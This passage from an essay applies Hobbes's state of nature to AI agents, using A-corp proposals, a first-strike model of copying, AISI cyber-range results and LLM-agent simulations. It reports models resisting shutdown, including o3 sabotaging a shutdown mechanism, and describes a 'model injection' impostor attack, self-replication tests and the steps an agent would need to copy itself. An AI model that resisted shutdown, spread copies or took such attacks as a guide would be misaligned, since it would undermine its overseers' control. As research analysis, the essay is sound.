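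For Hobbes's purposes, the most useful candidates are the instance and the agent with its operator, because both have something to lose and some means of protecting it, unlike the other candidates, which are a crowd and a file. The real party is whichever of the two decides to attack. An operator who orders an attack will treat the loss of an instance as minor, while an instance that attacks on its own initiative might see it as losing everything.

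### The A-corp and the artificial man

Arbel and colleagues propose creating a countable agent instead of trying to find one. Their "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, would be a legal person that humans own and AIs run. Like a company, it could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. When someone founded an A-corp, an AI manager would receive a secret digital key, and the law would treat anything signed with that key as the A-corp's act. The manager could issue weaker keys to its helpers, so that one instance might be allowed to inspect network settings and another to spend up to $100. A bank would check the signature against a public registry and wouldn't need to know whether it was dealing with the same instance as yesterday.

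The registry also requires the human owners to identify themselves, which establishes thin identity. Thick identity is supposed to follow from self-interest. Whatever an AI's goal is, it needs money and computing power to pursue it. A manager that gives full control to an AI with different goals can expect it to spend the A-corp's resources on those goals, and the manager would have no legal remedy. So managers should share control only with AIs whose goals match their own, and those that choose badly will run out of money and stop. The survivors would each pursue a coherent set of goals, without anyone having to look inside an AI.

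This argument rests on incentives, and nobody has yet tried an A-corp. Ordinary companies face the same pressures, but some last for decades with managers who work against each other. The sorting could be slow, and in the meantime the law would be punishing units whose parts have conflicting goals.

Hobbes calls the state an artificial man at the start of *Leviathan*, and in chapter 29 he describes how it dies. The commonwealth dissolves if an enemy wins a final victory. The sovereign is its "publique Soule", and once it has gone it can no longer govern the members, just as a departed soul cannot govern a carcass. As with the conquered peoples discussed earlier, the members live on and can look for protection elsewhere.

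Arbel and colleagues also think the death that counts is that of the artificial person, the A-corp. If Anthropic stops one instance and the A-corp carries on, the A-corp keeps its property and its promises still hold, so nothing that matters in law has died. If the A-corp dissolves, that is a real shutdown, even if the weights still exist. They concede that an instance might also care about its own survival, and could then resist being shut down even if the A-corp would continue.

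When an A-corp collapses, its members fare worse than Hobbes's subjects. People lived before there were commonwealths and can feed themselves, however badly, after one collapses. The instances of a bankrupt A-corp cannot pay for processors, so they stop at once unless another A-corp takes them on. An attacker can therefore kill the members along with the state by draining its bank account, whereas killing all the subjects of Hobbes's commonwealth would take a massacre.

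The internal diseases of commonwealths are easier to match. Hobbes thought most commonwealths die from bad construction, and the diseases he lists include difficulty in raising money and divided sovereignty. He singled out divided sovereignty because "Powers divided mutually destroy each other". Arbel and colleagues similarly predict that if two managers of an A-corp both hold full keys and want different things, each will hurry to spend the assets before the other can.

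The A-corp would still be a subject, not a sovereign. It needs a registry, courts that can seize its property, and laws that oblige banks to check its keys. Its owners can also distribute its assets to themselves and dissolve it, whereas nobody owns a state in that way. So the proposal shows how agents might become countable under a sovereign, but it is much less informative about agents that no court can reach. Hobbes might not have welcomed A-corps even under a sovereign. He counted a large number of corporations among the infirmities of a state, calling them "lesser Common-wealths in the bowels of a greater, like wormes".

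*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach more generally, treating personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer to solve practical problems and can divide up differently for different cases. An AI could then count as an individual for making contracts without anyone settling whether it is conscious. But this wouldn't change what an attacker can destroy, which the first-strike condition depends on.

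### Copying as protection

An agent with copies on many machines can lose one and keep running. Spinoza and Bull made a similar argument about states, which can survive attacks that would kill a person. The argument applies to agents only if an attack on one copy doesn't affect the others. That may be less likely for copies than for citizens, because copies have more in common.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose two agents of the same kind face each other, and let k be the chance that a surprise attack kills its victim. A victim that survives recovers fully and strikes back, with the same chance k of killing the attacker. Attacking has no other downside.

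A party that waits and then suffers an attack is either gone or whole, so on average it keeps r = 1 − k. A party that strikes first succeeds with chance k and keeps everything. If it fails, it has to face the counterattack, from which it keeps 1 − k on average. Its total is s = k + (1 − k)². Putting both into the first-strike condition gives

(1 − s) / (1 − r) = k(1 − k) / k = 1 − k

A frightened agent should therefore strike when it thinks it is more likely to be attacked than to survive an attack. The three cases below apply this rule to invented numbers.

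1. The agent runs on one machine, and an attack succeeds nine times in ten. Then k is 0.9, and the agent will strike if it puts the chance of being attacked above one in ten.
2. The agent has 20 copies on unrelated machines, and an attacker goes for all of them at once. Each copy still falls nine times in ten, but separately from the others, so the chance that all of them fall is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.12. One survivor is enough to restore the rest.
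3. The agent has 20 copies with a flaw in common. In half of all attacks the attacker knows the flaw, and every copy falls. In the other half they fall separately, with a chance of 0.8 each, so any single copy is still lost nine times in ten overall. The chance of losing all 20 is now about 0.51.

| Case | k | r | s | Striking pays when q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.910 | 0.10 |
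| 20 scattered copies | 0.122 | 0.878 | 0.893 | 0.88 |
| 20 copies with a shared flaw | 0.506 | 0.494 | 0.750 | 0.49 |

The scattered agent keeps almost as much after an attack as the state that lost a province in the earlier example, even though each of its copies is as easy to kill as the agent on one machine. Copying can therefore protect an agent as size protects a state, provided that the agent or its operator can place copies on unrelated machines. Researchers have begun to measure the abilities this requires.

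The shared flaw removes a large part of the benefit of having copies, and adding more copies doesn't restore it. Even with a thousand copies, the threshold in the third case is still 0.5, because the attacker knows the flaw half the time, and then the number of copies doesn't matter. Copies give protection when they fail separately. Citizens do this without anyone planning it, because they differ from one another, so no single trick kills them all.

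Losing access to a model can affect every instance at once, as a shared flaw can. The freight company rents its model, so if the developer closes its account, all forty instances stop, wherever they are running. A rival could cause this by stealing the account or by convincing the developer that the company was breaking its rules. Backups can also fail together. If an attacker tampers with an agent's memory and the operator makes copies before noticing, those copies will all contain the tampering.

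Scattering copies barely changes how risky it is to attack. In the second case s is 0.893, against 0.910 for one machine, because although the attack will probably fail, the attacker has copies of its own and a counterattack probably won't destroy it. Fear gives such agents little reason to fight, but greed could. In this model, an agent will attack even a neighbour it knows to be harmless if destroying it brings a prize worth more than 1 − k. For agents on single machines a prize of 0.1 is enough, while scattered ones need 0.88. But a thief might take over only two of the twenty machines instead of destroying its victim. The victim may then decide that retaliation isn't worth the trouble, and the result would be constant petty theft.

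An operator could use models from several developers so that its agents don't all share the same flaw. But sameness is also the best reason for copies to trust each other. Arbel and colleagues suggest that an instance able to discover its own goals could infer those of an exact copy, but not those of another company's model. They also see sameness as a risk for the law, and mention that governments might require varied training to prevent a "monoculture of AI goals".

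### Do copies have common aims?

These calculations all treat the twenty copies as one party that doesn't care which of them survives. If each copy cares only about itself, each has an r of 0.1, the same as the agent on one machine.

Identical weights don't settle whether two instances are one agent, because a goal can refer to the one who has it. Philosophers call such goals indexical. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend does it. Arbel and colleagues describe a Claude instance that discovers it wants all instances of its model to help their users and reduce harm. It could start copies of itself without worry, since they would use the money as it would have. Another instance might find that it wants to be the one who helps, and would then have reason to keep its keys away from its copies. Even if the two had the same training, they differ in what each means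 by "I".

Different instructions divide copies further. In another of their examples, one Claude instance must book a flight to Istanbul and another a flight to Copenhagen. Both might be content with any flight, or each might fight for its own. The conflict is clearer if two operators in a dispute over fees, say the freight company and the port, rent the same model. If the instances serve their operators, they are opponents with the same weights, but if they favour each other, neither operator can rely on its agent.

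The evidence that models care about their copies is slight. Arbel and colleagues cite Palisade Research's experiments on whether models would interfere with being shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the researchers told them that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues read this as a sign that some models extend a kind of self-concern to their copies, since losing one copy mattered more when there were no others. But the added sentence also makes the shutdown sound more final and dramatic, and a model trained on human stories might respond to that alone. The experiment didn't test whether a model would give up anything for a copy.

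Goedecke, who thinks current models don't treat another instance's task as their own, gives further reasons for doubt. The instructions agents write for their helpers can be harsh, and when instances work together, one is normally in charge. Developers train models to be better at their own tasks, and he sees little effort to make copies work together as equals. He allows that a developer could give a model a strong enough personality that all its copies would regard themselves as one, but doubts that this would make a better product. His evidence is mostly his own observation of how people now build agents, so it could go out of date quickly.

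In chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes asks why bees and ants can live together without a common power when people cannot. He answers that they don't compete for honour and that their common good is the same as their private good. Copies of one model that all want the same outcome, whoever achieves it, would fit this description and need no common power. Copies with separate tasks would be more like his human allies, who combine against an enemy and then, when he is gone, "by the difference of their interests dissolve". Sharing a model might help such copies predict one another and reach agreements, but they would still have reasons to quarrel.

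A shared identity would expose agents to impostors. Goedecke imagines a "model injection" attack, in which an outsider poses as another copy and persuades an agent that it already believes something. The idea has some basis in practice. He notes that when agents under test at OpenAI hacked another company, they suspected an impostor on their shared message board. Copies could protect themselves by demanding proof of identity, such as the A-corp's keys. But a copy that had stolen a key, or one whose memory an attacker had altered, would still pass the check.

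## Measurements of speed, equality and shelter among AI agents

Three of the critics' reasons for exempting states can be measured among AI agents: a state survives the first blow, states are unequal, and territory keeps attackers at a distance. For agents, surviving the first blow depends heavily on speed, since a victim that notices an attack in time can respond.

Most of the measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. AISI runs these tests partly to warn people who defend company networks, so the models attack a simulated network rather than another agent.

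### Speed

One of AISI's simulated networks, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four sections. Experts built in weaknesses that can be exploited in a 32-step attack, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. The model starts with access to the network and an instruction to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

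Some models can do work that would take an expert several working days. AISI's results don't show how quickly the models do it, because AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and reported progress by the number of tokens processed.

AISI's "Zero Energy" is a harder test that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity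 test in five hours*.

Even a five-hour attack is slow compared with stabbing a sleeping man. Like war in Clausewitz's account, it consists of many separate actions, and the victim could interrupt any of them. The victim's safety depends on how long the attack lasts relative to how alert the victim is.

Suppose that the victim has a 10% chance of noticing the attack each hour, that an attack it notices always fails, and that one it misses always kills. The chance that the attack succeeds is 0.9 raised to the power of the number of hours it takes. This is k in the earlier model of copying, the chance that a surprise attack kills. In that model, a frightened agent strikes when q, the chance of being attacked, is above 1 − k. The hours in the table are AISI's, and the other figures are calculated from them using the invented 10%.

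| Attack | Hours | k | Striking pays when q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, median run | 42.6 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, median run | 15.4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest run | 5.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

Faster attacks alone raise the number of these parties that might strike out of fear from almost none to many. But victims can also become more alert. If the victim has a 30% chance of noticing an attack in each hour, the fastest attack succeeds only about 15% of the time, and the threshold goes back up to 0.85. An agent that checks its own machines every minute might have a much higher chance of noticing, so it isn't obvious that speed favours the attacker.

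Programs can harm each other faster than people can follow. In an essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vincent Boulanin and two colleagues describe the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacting to each other contributed to a 15-minute fall in the US stock market that cost about $1 trillion. The damage came from the programs' interaction, and none had to break into another's machine.

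### From networks to agents

Success against a simulated network is only indirect evidence that one agent could kill another. In "Zero Energy", the goal was to gain administrative control of one part of the network. An attacker with that control can probably stop any agent running there, but the operator may be able to restart the agent from backups. The test therefore measures the chance of a break-in, which may be higher than the chance of killing an agent.

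It could also understate the danger, because an attacker may not need the whole network if it can corrupt the agent's memory or get its account closed. Boulanin and colleagues warn that outsiders can trick agents into giving away valuable information, a weakness ordinary servers don't have.

The conditions favoured the attacker. "The Last Ones" had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. "Zero Energy" had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI responded to incidents, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. An attacker that has to hide might therefore need longer than the times in the table. On the other hand, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the models had no internet access, and AISI thinks that bigger budgets or better supporting software could improve the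 results.

The closest thing to a duel is a test on what Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* calls "dynamic cyber ranges", simulated networks where one AI attacks while another defends. The company argues that testing an attacker on a network that doesn't react reveals little about how it would fare against an automated defender. That's a fair point, though the company sells security products and has an interest in making it. In such a test, the defender can lose its network, but the attacker has nothing of its own to lose. Neither side chooses between striking and waiting, which is the choice Hobbes's argument is about.

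In Core War, a programming game from 1984, players write short programs that share the memory of a simulated computer, and each program tries to make the others crash. Some survive by copying themselves faster than their opponents can destroy them, so copying protects a program in at least one kind of fight. But the programs are written to fight, so a match can't show whether they would otherwise have left each other alone, and they have no operators to restart them. Neither Core War nor the dynamic ranges measure k, which is how often one present-day agent could permanently disable another.

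Part of the difficulty, according to Boulanin and colleagues, is that testing how agents interact requires agents from different laboratories, and when they wrote in 2025 no framework required or enabled laboratories to run such tests together. They worry about a spiral in which one state's attacking agent learns that aggression works and another state's defending agent learns that counterattack protects better than passive defence. They offer no experimental evidence for this possibility.

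### Equality

Two instances of one model with the same instructions and computing power are more alike than any two people, because they have had the same training, while even identical twins have lived different lives. Hobbes's argument that equal time gives equal experience holds almost perfectly for them, at least until their tasks diverge.

Copies of the same model don't always perform equally, because chance affects what a model does. The April version of Mythos Preview attempted "The Last Ones" ten times, achieving a complete takeover three times and failing seven times. So if two copies fought, the winner might be whichever happened on the right idea first. This is close to Hobbes's view that individuals are equal enough that none can be sure of winning.

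The differences between models are much larger. The strongest are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model only through an interface it controls, while anyone can download the weights of an open model and run it privately. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the two kinds. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months before it. On the simulated networks, it matched a model almost seven months older. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

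Newer estimates fall in about the same range. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted by Help Net Security in December, estimates a lag of four to six months and expects open models to match the Astra models' hacking skills during 2027. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research organisation Epoch AI and puts Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the leading closed models. Epoch AI finds that the lag in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026.

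A lag of a few months matters because the models improve quickly. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task a leading model could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model 4 to 7 months behind can manage tasks roughly a third to a half as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since beaten the trend, so the true difference may be larger.

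The gap can also decide whether a model succeeds at all. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test asked models to turn 41 known flaws in a web browser's code into working attacks. Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome, control over what the target machine runs, while the strongest closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, about as far as Opus 4.6, which was released five months earlier. The strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps.

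In other tests the weaker model still has a fair chance. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and Sol 17%, and neither solved any at the highest level. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes a test by the evaluation company Vals, reported in November 2026, in which an open model from DeepSeek met 73% of its objectives in two simulated networks and a restricted OpenAI model met 81%. The gap was wider in the harder network, where the DeepSeek model met 21 of 31 objectives and the OpenAI model met 27.

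These tests measure how often different attackers defeat the same target. None sets a weak agent against a strong one, so they don't directly test Hobbes's claim that the weakest can kill the strongest. How easy an agent is to kill depends mainly on its defences, and a strong agent on a poorly secured machine may be easier to kill than a weak one on a well-secured machine. Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, so it can sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network, whichever agents run on it. So a weaker agent might well be able to kill a stronger one.

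Hobbes's weak man could also make up for his weakness by finding allies, and a weak agent can do so by trying repeatedly. An attacker that succeeds once in ten attempts has about a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 independent attempts. The newer Mythos Preview, which succeeds six times in ten, needs only three attempts to exceed 90%. But repeated attempts work only if the victim doesn't notice the failures. A victim that notices the first one can repair the weakness or strike back, which leaves the weak attacker with little more than its original one-in-ten chance. Repetition also doesn't help a model whose chance of success is close to zero, as GPT-5.6 Sol's was on "Zero Energy".

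At the prices in AISI's July comparison, one run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An operator could therefore buy about 70 runs of V4-Pro for the price of one run of Opus. This resembles Hobbes's confederacy of the weak, but V4-Pro did poorly on "The Last Ones", and more runs don't help if they all get stuck at the same step.

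A larger budget also makes the same model more capable. AISI found that models kept making progress on "The Last Ones" up to the 100-million-token limit, and that recent models gained most from the extra tokens. If that continues, spending will widen the gap between strong and weak models, because the best models will gain the most from each additional dollar. Two operators renting identical models could be as unequal as a great power and a small state if one can pay for a thousand times as much computing.

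The strongest models are also the most restricted. A developer can monitor a closed model's users, block dangerous requests and ban accounts, and UK AISI had to test the Astra models with such safeguards off. AISI notes that developers lose most of these controls once they release a model's weights. AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. An agent built on an open model may therefore be more dangerous than one built on a stronger closed model that refuses to attack.

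The measurements suggest that agents are unequal in power, as states are, but perhaps equally vulnerable, as Hobbes's individuals are. Inequality among agents is also less stable than inequality among states. A large country usually stays larger than its neighbour for generations, but an agent with the best model may lose its lead within a year. A strong party that expects its rival to catch up has a reason to attack while it can still win easily, and Bull's great powers mostly lack that incentive.

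### Shelter

Territory can give a state natural defences such as mountains, but an agent's operator has to build and maintain substitutes. The NCSC's advice to companies, as Help Net Security and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* summarise it, is in effect a list of such substitutes. It applies to machines that run agents as much as to any others.

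Isolation is the closest equivalent to distance. The NCSC tells companies to remove internet access from systems that don't need it and to put the rest behind a private network or an identity check. Keys, such as passkeys and protected administrator accounts, limit who can get in. Continuous monitoring serves the same purpose as Hobbes's spies on the frontier. It raises the hourly chance of noticing an attack, which the table above depends on. Isolation, keys and monitoring all reduce k.

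Backups raise r, the value of having waited and then suffered an attack, because they let the operator restore what it lost. They don't make a break-in less likely. The NCSC specifies *tested* backups, and wants companies to be able to isolate damaged systems while keeping essential ones running. An operator that can do this resembles a state that loses a province and carries on.

States have no close equivalent to patching, the repair of known flaws in software. When someone discovers how to exploit a flaw in a program, everyone who runs it becomes vulnerable at the same moment, whereas a mountain range doesn't become easier to cross overnight because of a discovery abroad. The NCSC now wants companies to repair such flaws within hours instead of days. An agent's protection is therefore only as good as its latest patch, and it is hard to know from one week to the next how safe the agent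 is.

AI can speed up the repairs too. Mediafax published a summary of a study comparing 13 large US firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese technology firms that did not. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws. However, Anthropic chose the firms, and the gain was only about 40% when they were compared with 26 large firms from outside China. Disclosed flaws also still have to be repaired.

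"Zero Energy" is the best available measurement of how much shelter is worth, since AISI designed it to resist attack. It has three separate administrative zones, a special workstation for the most powerful accounts, and protected internal traffic. Engadget reports that AISI spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. The defences held every time against GPT-5.6 Sol but failed in all 12 runs against GPT-6.2 Astra, so how much shelter they gave depended on the attacker.

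That somewhat overstates the failure. A setup mistake let the models reach internal systems without first getting through the outward-facing machines, so the outer defences went largely untested. AISI plans to test starting positions both inside and outside the network in the next version. The software also lacked the latest patches, and one of Windows's stronger protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

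An agent might also seek shelter by spreading copies of itself to other machines. In AISI's tests of the skills models would need to replicate themselves, the success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI cautions that success in a controlled test doesn't mean a model could do the same under real conditions. To copy itself without help, an agent would have to obtain its own weights, find a machine to run them on, pay for it, and keep the copy running without the machine's owner noticing. If a model had a 60% chance of succeeding at each step in turn, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time.

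How easily an agent can obtain its own weights depends on whether its model is open or closed. An agent running on an open model can download them from a public site. An agent running on a closed model would have to steal them from the developer, who has strong reasons to guard them. Starting more instances through the developer's interface gives the agent little shelter, since they all depend on the same account.

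### Dependence on hosts

Vattel thought states could do without a master because they can meet most of their own needs. AI agents can meet hardly any of theirs, since they can't make processors or generate electricity.

Most agents depend on a host, the company that owns the machines they run on. Agents on closed models also depend on the developer, who can withdraw the model, as AISI notes. An open model frees the operator from the developer. AISI describes such models as a dependable base that providers can't change or retire, and users can run them privately for the cost of the computing. But the operator still needs electricity and chips, which few companies make.

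Agents are easier to kill because they depend on hosts. An attacker can cut off an agent's computing power without reaching the agent itself, and a single failure at a large host could stop thousands of agents that have nothing else in common. This dependence might also restrain agents. Two agents in the same data centre would both stop if one brought it down, so neither has much reason to attack the data centre, though they may still attack each other. An agent that runs elsewhere has no such reason to hold back.

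A host can shut down an aggressive agent by turning off its machine, which no state can do to a neighbour. The host can do this only to its own tenants, and only if it notices the aggression in time. An operator can escape this power by buying its own hardware and running an open model there, which brings its agent as close to having territory as any agent can come.

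## Simulations that put AI agents in a state of nature

The models in AISI's tests attacked because someone told them to. Since 2019, several research groups have built small simulated worlds in which agents can choose to work, trade, steal or kill. Many of these researchers wanted to learn about human societies or the safety of AI products, so their simulations only partly suit Hobbes's question.

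### Learning agents that vote for a sovereign

An early example is *Escaping the State of Nature*, William Long's 2019 undergraduate thesis at Harvard. Its agents use Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps an estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation and gradually favours the most rewarding ones.

Long follows the philosopher Brian Skyrms in treating the social contract as a stag hunt, a game based on a story by Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a deer only if both stay at their posts, but either can leave to chase a hare. In Long's version, each gets 4 if both stay and 1 if both leave. If only one leaves, the one who leaves gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Let p be the chance that the other hunter stays. Staying is worth 4p and leaving is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so a hunter should stay if p is above one half. In a prisoner's dilemma, cheating pays more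 whatever the other player does.

The first-strike condition works like the stag hunt as long as s is below 1, because the party prefers peace and attacks only if it doubts its neighbour. If victory is worth more than peace, it is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Long attributes defection in the stag hunt to fear, and defection in the prisoner's dilemma to both fear and greed.

Long's "Civilization Game" spreads such a dilemma over many moves. Long adds three features to ordinary Q-learning. Each agent takes into account that its opponents are learning too, the agents can decide by majority vote, and a vote can set up a Sovereign that changes the rewards the agents learn from, much as a ruler's punishments make crime less rewarding. Long reports that agents with these features learn to cooperate, whereas standard learning agents often fail to cooperate when cheating brings an immediate reward.

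In Long's game, the software counts the votes and carries out the result, so the agents don't face Hobbes's problem of promises that nobody can enforce. The experiment is stronger evidence that a sovereign helps such agents than that they could set one up on their own.

### Nine farmers and a Leviathan

Later experiments replaced these learners with language models, which are trained on a great deal of human writing. In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) put nine agents running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in a world of farmland. An earlier simulation had cast language-model agents as countries, but here each agent is a farmer with 10 units of land and 2 units of food, who eats 1 unit of food a day.

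Each day an agent may farm, trade, rob someone or give something away. A farmer harvests food equal to its land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. The victim of a robbery can resist or concede. If it resists, the outcome depends on chance and on the two agents' strength. If it concedes, it becomes the robber's permanent subordinate and can never again refuse the robber anything. In return, the robber is supposed to protect it from others. If the robber later concedes to someone else, all its subordinates pass to the new superior.

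Dai and colleagues set three tests of whether the result resembles Hobbes's account:

1. The agents begin with a great deal of conflict, measured as the share of their actions that are robberies.
2. They form contracts, meaning concessions, until every agent answers to one sovereign.
3. Under the sovereign, they rob less and trade more successfully.

In all four runs with the standard settings, every agent ended up under one sovereign. In the run that Dai and colleagues describe day by day, robberies made up more than 60% of actions at first, and the last agent submitted on day 21. The averages over all 85 runs, including those with changed settings, show the same pattern less sharply.

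| Share of all actions | Before the sovereign | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robberies | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robberies that the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Offers to trade | 13.2% | 22.8% |
| Trades accepted | 4.4% | 6.8% |

By these measures the agents pass all three tests, though the evidence for the third is weaker than it seems. Once there was a sovereign, the agents offered more trades but were no more willing to accept them. They accepted about a third of offers before and 30% afterwards.

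The rules also make a single sovereign hard to avoid. Each time an independent agent concedes, the number of independent groups falls by one, and it can never rise because no subordinate can leave or rebel. Nine groups become one after eight such concessions. The runs can show how long this takes, but a lasting balance between, say, three lords could hardly emerge unless the agents stopped conceding altogether. Some of the fall in violence also follows from the rules, since a subordinate may not resist its superior.

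The result also differs from the social contract that Dai and colleagues have in mind. Hobbes distinguishes a commonwealth that people set up by agreeing with each other from one that a conqueror acquires when the defeated submit to save their lives. The simulated farmers give in one at a time to whoever keeps robbing them, which is much closer to conquest.

The agents rob mostly because of their instructions, not because they are starving. The instructions tell each agent that it is self-centred, that ethics don't restrain it, that at the beginning it can gain food by robbing, and that glory is more important than self-preservation. Dai and colleagues call the starting position one of natural scarcity, but a farmer with 10 units of land harvests 5 units of food on an average day and eats 1, so nine farmers who left each other alone would have lived comfortably.

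Dai and colleagues built Hobbes's rough equality into their simulation by drawing the agents' strengths from a narrow range, so that no agent would dominate too early. By their formula, an agent with a strength of 0.9 beats one with 0.5 only about 60% of the time. But the agents aren't in the same danger as Hobbes's individuals, because an agent that loses a fight loses food, land or rank, and never directly its life.

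### Changing the settings

Dai and colleagues then changed one setting at a time, running each new value three times. Changing the agents' aggressiveness, their covetousness or the spread of their strengths had little effect, and populations of 5 and 15 behaved much like the original 9. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that the result is robust, but they concede that the model may respond little to individual words in its instructions, in which case an agent told that its aggressiveness is 0.8 might behave like any other.

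The length of agents' memory mattered more. Agents normally remembered their last 30 actions, and a commonwealth formed sooner when they could remember further back. With a memory of one day, it took more than 90 days on average, and Dai and colleagues also discuss a case in which it never formed. This is probably because the instructions tell agents to concede only to someone who has beaten them many times, so an agent that can't remember its defeats has no reason to give in.

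The most surprising result came when Dai and colleagues lowered top-p, a setting that restricts the model to its most likely next words, from 1 to 0.5. The agents then did nothing except rob and resist robbery. Dai and colleagues had written the instructions so that the most likely answer would also be the most rational one, so by their own standard the more rational agents stayed at war. Hobbes thought reason shows people the way out of war. Dai and colleagues suggest that such agents may just need a longer simulation to get there than the team was able to run.

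The standard runs used a setting of 1, at the other end of the range, where the agents sometimes gave nonsensical answers, such as choosing to "inherit" their own land. So submission depended on agents departing from their most likely answer, and some of those departures may have been errors.

Dai and colleagues call their result "structurally Hobbesian" but say it doesn't reproduce the psychology Hobbes describes, including the fear of death. They don't treat it as evidence about any real society or about the models' motives. They also say that nine agents are far too few to represent a moderately complex community, and that some runs stopped early because the agents' memories no longer fitted into the model's input. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025), a review of such simulations, goes further and describes the approach as closely aligned with Hobbes's original vision. That seems to overstate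 the similarity, because the simulation's rules lead so directly to one sovereign.

### Governors and punishers

Another simulation of a stateless society supports the claim that a government reduces fighting. In *MASS* (2026), agents divide up resources through conflict and cooperation. Conflict uses up about 23% of the society's resources while there is no government, and less than 10% once leaders have emerged and the system has settled. *MASS* presents this as support for the theory that states can't form without conflict, but a state forming during a conflict doesn't show that the conflict was necessary. Testing that would take runs in which the agents had no reason to fight.

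Agents may also keep order without a sovereign if they punish each other. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, Dissanayake, De Silva and colleagues (2025) simulated eight agents dining in two groups. Each group split its bill, which tempts diners to order something expensive at the others' expense. The agents' strategies came from an older mathematical model by Boyd and Richerson, in which cooperation lasts only if enough members are willing to punish cheats. After each meal, the agents could compare results and copy a more successful strategy. Punishment supported cooperation even when the initial mix of strategies changed.

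This is limited evidence for reciprocity, the fifth of the critics' reasons, because the researchers assigned the strategies and so told some agents to punish. Punishing is also fairly safe in a restaurant. In Hobbes's state of nature, a punisher has to worry that the person he punishes will kill him.

### Agents that can kill

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, built a harsher world by adapting Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple programs search a grid for sugar. Their agents run on language models, spend energy whenever they move or rest, and die if they run out. Agents can collect energy, share it, reproduce, and "attack and kill" others nearby to take their energy. The instructions explain the rules but don't tell the agents to survive.

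When energy was plentiful, agents shared and reproduced without anyone asking them to. In larger groups, with a limit of 60 agents, those running on GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally, while those running on GPT-4.1-mini mostly reproduced and shared little.

The best-known result comes from a smaller test. Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side, each with 20 units of energy and no source of more. They tested eight models with and without the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" in the instructions. The table gives the percentage of trials in which an agent attacked or shared.

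| Model | Attacked | Attacked, "game" | Shared | Shared, "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 16.7 | 0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83.3 | 100 |
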